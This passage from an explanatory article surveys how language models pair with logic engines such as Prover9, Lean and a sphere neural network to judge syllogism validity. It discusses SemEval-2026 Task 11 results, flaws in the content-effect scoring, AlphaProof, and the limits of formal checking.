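|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 translates, Prover9 decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 translates, then decides from the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 decides from the English | 84.2% | 14.7 |

The benefit came from using Prover9 for the inference. The formulas alone didn't help Qwen3 and may have made it worse. They still contained words such as "computer" as labels, so the content remained visible.

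The system made ten mistakes on the official English test, but Kartáč and colleagues consider only four of them clear translation failures. The other six came from differences between Aristotelian and modern logic, or from wordings such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant", which the organizers interpreted as "no flowers are plants" and the system as "not every flower is a plant".

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a short program instead of a theorem prover. They first had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument as statements in a standard form, such as "All A are B". The program then identified which of the 256 possible forms of syllogism the argument had and checked whether it was one of the 24 valid ones. This method got every problem right in the English test. It also got every problem right in the 12-language test, with an extra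 step that translated words like "all" and "some" into English. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score by looking up the 24 forms.

A correct verdict doesn't prove the translation was faithful. In the example Muhamad and colleagues use to explain their method, one premise is "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice", but all three rewritten sentences begin with "All". The verdict is still correct because both the original argument and the rewritten one are invalid.

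Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used logical notation without a logic engine. They trained models with fewer than a billion weights to judge validity from the English text, from formulas written by ChatGPT, or from both. With both, their best-scoring model was right 91% of the time. A version trained on the English alone was right 93% of the time, and one trained on the formulas alone was right 66% of the time. The researchers had checked all the test formulas by hand, so a theorem prover should have done far better with the same formulas.

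Fine-tuning worked well on somewhat larger models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on syllogisms that had placeholders instead of real nouns. It did slightly better than the small model with Prover9:

| System (English test) | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | List of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
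| Gemini 3 Flash alone | The model | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues | The model | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
| Abi Akl and colleagues, text and formulas | The model | 90.6% | 8.6 | 27.8 |

The top two systems have very different scores, although Gemini 3 Flash on its own got only about three more problems wrong. Kartáč and colleagues criticize the scoring formula for this. Each group has about 48 problems, so a single mistake lowers one group's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and produces a content effect of about 1. That one mistake cuts the score from 100 to about 58.

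The measured content effect also can't be zero unless all four groups have exactly the same accuracy, which is unlikely even for a system with no bias. If such a system has accuracy a (as a fraction) and there are N problems in each group, the expected content effect is about

200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For a system that is right 98% of the time, this comes to 2.3 points on the English test, which lowers its score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Flash's 2.1 points are about what an unbiased model would get, so this test gives no real evidence that it has belief bias.

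### Checking a proof someone else found

Prover9 searches for a proof by itself, which works for syllogisms but rarely for research mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean lets a person or a model find the proof, and then checks it. In Lean, the tomato argument and its proof look like this:

```
example {Thing : Type} (Animal Human Tomato : Thing → Prop)
    (p1 : ∃ x, Animal x ∧ Human x)
    (p2 : ∀ x, Animal x → Tomato x) :
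    ∃ x, Human x ∧ Tomato x :=
  match p1 with
  | ⟨a, isAnimal, isHuman⟩ => ⟨a, isHuman, p2 a isAnimal⟩
```

The last line names an animal `a` that is human and applies the second premise to show that `a` is a tomato. If the second premise used "some" instead of "all", this step would break the rules and Lean would reject the proof.

A small program called the kernel does the final check, and it is the only part that has to be trustworthy. The model that proposes the steps can guess wildly because the kernel rejects its bad guesses.

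AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines Lean with reward training. A language model first translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean, often in many versions. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but the altered statements were still good practice. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement. At each point, its network proposed next steps and estimated how promising each approach was. Lean carried out the legal steps and returned what was left to prove. Whenever AlphaProof completed a proof, training made the steps that led to it more likely.

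At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some of the proofs took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before returning to the original. At the next year's Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary language instead of Lean, and human graders checked their proofs.

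In 2026, Lean is most useful when a model's proof is too long or obscure for people to check, as with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Readers can then skip the proof, but they still have to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they express the right theorem. This is the translation problem again, though a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Readers also have to notice what the formal version leaves out, such as all but one of the exotic four-dimensional spheres.

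### Reasoning by building a counterexample

A neural network can also be designed to follow exact rules. Dong, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, describe a sphere neural network, which represents each set as a circle on the surface of a sphere and each sentence as a relation between two circles:

| Sentence | Relation |
|---|---|
| All X are Y | X's circle is inside Y's |
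| No X are Y | The circles are apart |
| Some X are Y | The circles are not apart |
| Some X are not Y | X's circle is not inside Y's |

To test an argument, the network looks for an arrangement of circles that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. It starts with all the circles in the same place, then moves and resizes them to reduce a penalty for the relations that don't yet hold. If the penalty reaches zero, the arrangement is a counterexample and the argument is invalid. In the tomato argument, the animal circle has to be inside the tomato circle and the human circle has to overlap the animal circle, so the human circle can't be separate from the tomato circle.

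Failing to find a counterexample normally proves little, because the search may have missed one. Dong and colleagues rely on a mathematical guarantee that their method finds a counterexample in a single round of training whenever one exists, so a failure means that the argument is valid. They tested all 256 forms of syllogism on spheres of ten different dimensions, and all 2,560 verdicts were correct. The network accepted the 24 forms valid in traditional logic, including nine that modern logic rejects. It accepted those nine because it represents sets as spheres, which always have some size, so no set can be empty.

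For comparison, the researchers took a network that had learned classic syllogisms from pictures and retrained it on a task from an experiment with monkeys. In the task, a grape is in one of two jars, one jar turns out to be empty, and so the grape must be in the other. The network learned the task perfectly, but its accuracy fell to between 46% and 75% when the pictures looked different, and to 6% on the syllogisms it had mastered.

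The sphere network avoids these failures because it doesn't learn from examples. It is more like a logic engine than a language model because it only accepts sentences already sorted into one of the permitted types. Something else still has to translate ordinary language into those types.

Dong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the 256 forms of syllogism in four versions. It had to judge each one and draw a diagram of circles where possible.

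| Terms in the syllogisms | Correct verdicts, out of 256 | Of these, with a wrong diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 255 | 16 |
| Pairs of unrelated words | 255 | 21 |
| Single letters | 251 | 15 |
| Long random strings | 256 | 25 |

They conclude that GPT-5 is unreliable, because even when all its verdicts were right, about a tenth of its diagrams were wrong. But GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 99.3% of all cases, far above the 75% they cite for older models as evidence that language models struggle with syllogisms. The wrong diagrams show that a model's explanation can't serve as a proof of its answer, but the answers weren't necessarily guesses, since drawing the circles is a separate task. The test also didn't compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones, so it can't show whether GPT-5 has belief bias.

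### What the engine can't settle

The translating model may have the biases that the engine is supposed to remove, though there is little sign of this on short syllogisms. Even an unbiased system as accurate as the one with Prover9 would show a content effect of about 2 points on the 500 practice problems, close to the 2.3 that Kartáč and colleagues measured. Longer texts are riskier because they can reasonably be formalized in many ways, and a model may pick the one that leads to a sensible conclusion. Hiding the conclusion while the model translates the premises should help, as should replacing nouns with letters.

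A strictly literal translation causes a different problem, as with Harry and his book, but the model can fix it by adding the premise that Harry is a person. Ye and colleagues found that models often supply such common knowledge, for instance that "animals" in a farm problem means the chickens and the cows. The model can also add premises that are only plausible, but these appear in the list of formulas, where a person can see them and object.

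A logic engine doesn't check whether the premises are true, so a proof alone isn't a reason to believe the conclusion. A proof of an absurd conclusion can still be useful, because it shows that at least one premise is false. For example, "all animals are tomatoes" and "some animals are human" together imply that some humans are tomatoes. Since no humans are tomatoes and some animals are human, the first premise must be false.

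Contradictory premises are more dangerous, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. If a company's rules say both that contractors get paid leave and that they don't, a theorem prover could use those two rules to prove an unrelated claim, such as that every visitor owns the building. A system can guard against this by first checking whether the premises can all be true together, as the solver in *SatLM* does.

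Much everyday reasoning also doesn't fit standard logic, in which a new premise can never cancel a conclusion. People who hear that someone struck a match may conclude that it lit, then change their minds when they learn it was wet. Some engines handle rules with exceptions, and some of this reasoning can be written for an ordinary solver. Ye and colleagues tested their system on puzzles about a board game in which rules conflict and some take priority over others. It got 79% right, compared with 61% for step-by-step reasoning. Other engines work with probabilities, but a person or model has to supply the numbers, and will supply bad ones after anchoring on an irrelevant figure.

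### When is the engine still worth using?

For a single argument with two premises, a strong model no longer needs an engine. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 almost always gave the right verdict without one, and the fine-tuned models of Shaikh and colleagues made no mistakes on the English syllogisms. An engine can make a strong model perform worse if translating the problem into formal logic loses information, as happened to GPT-4 on simple rule problems.

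A logic engine helps more when the model is small or the chain of reasoning is long. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 63% of thousand-step proofs, whereas an engine that works correctly adds no errors of its own. But no program can decide every question in first-order logic, so an engine may run out of time without an answer.

An engine can also be used to check a model's own reasoning. GPT-4 made mostly different mistakes with Prover9 than without it. Of the 182 FOLIO problems that Olausson and colleagues used, it got 45 wrong by reasoning step by step and 50 wrong with the prover, but only 21 wrong both ways. Of those 21 problems, 16 were ambiguous or faulty. So when the two methods agreed, the answer was wrong at most 16% of the time, compared with 25% for step-by-step reasoning alone. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin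 and Diallo (2026) also rely on agreement, in their case to save effort. Five language model classifiers vote on each syllogism, and a solver decides the answer only when they disagree.

Checking a translation by hand takes time, which is hard to justify for a question someone asks once. It makes more sense for an agency that decides thousands of benefit claims under the same regulations. Experts can check the formal version of the rules once, and the agency can then reuse it for every claim, translating only the facts of each case.
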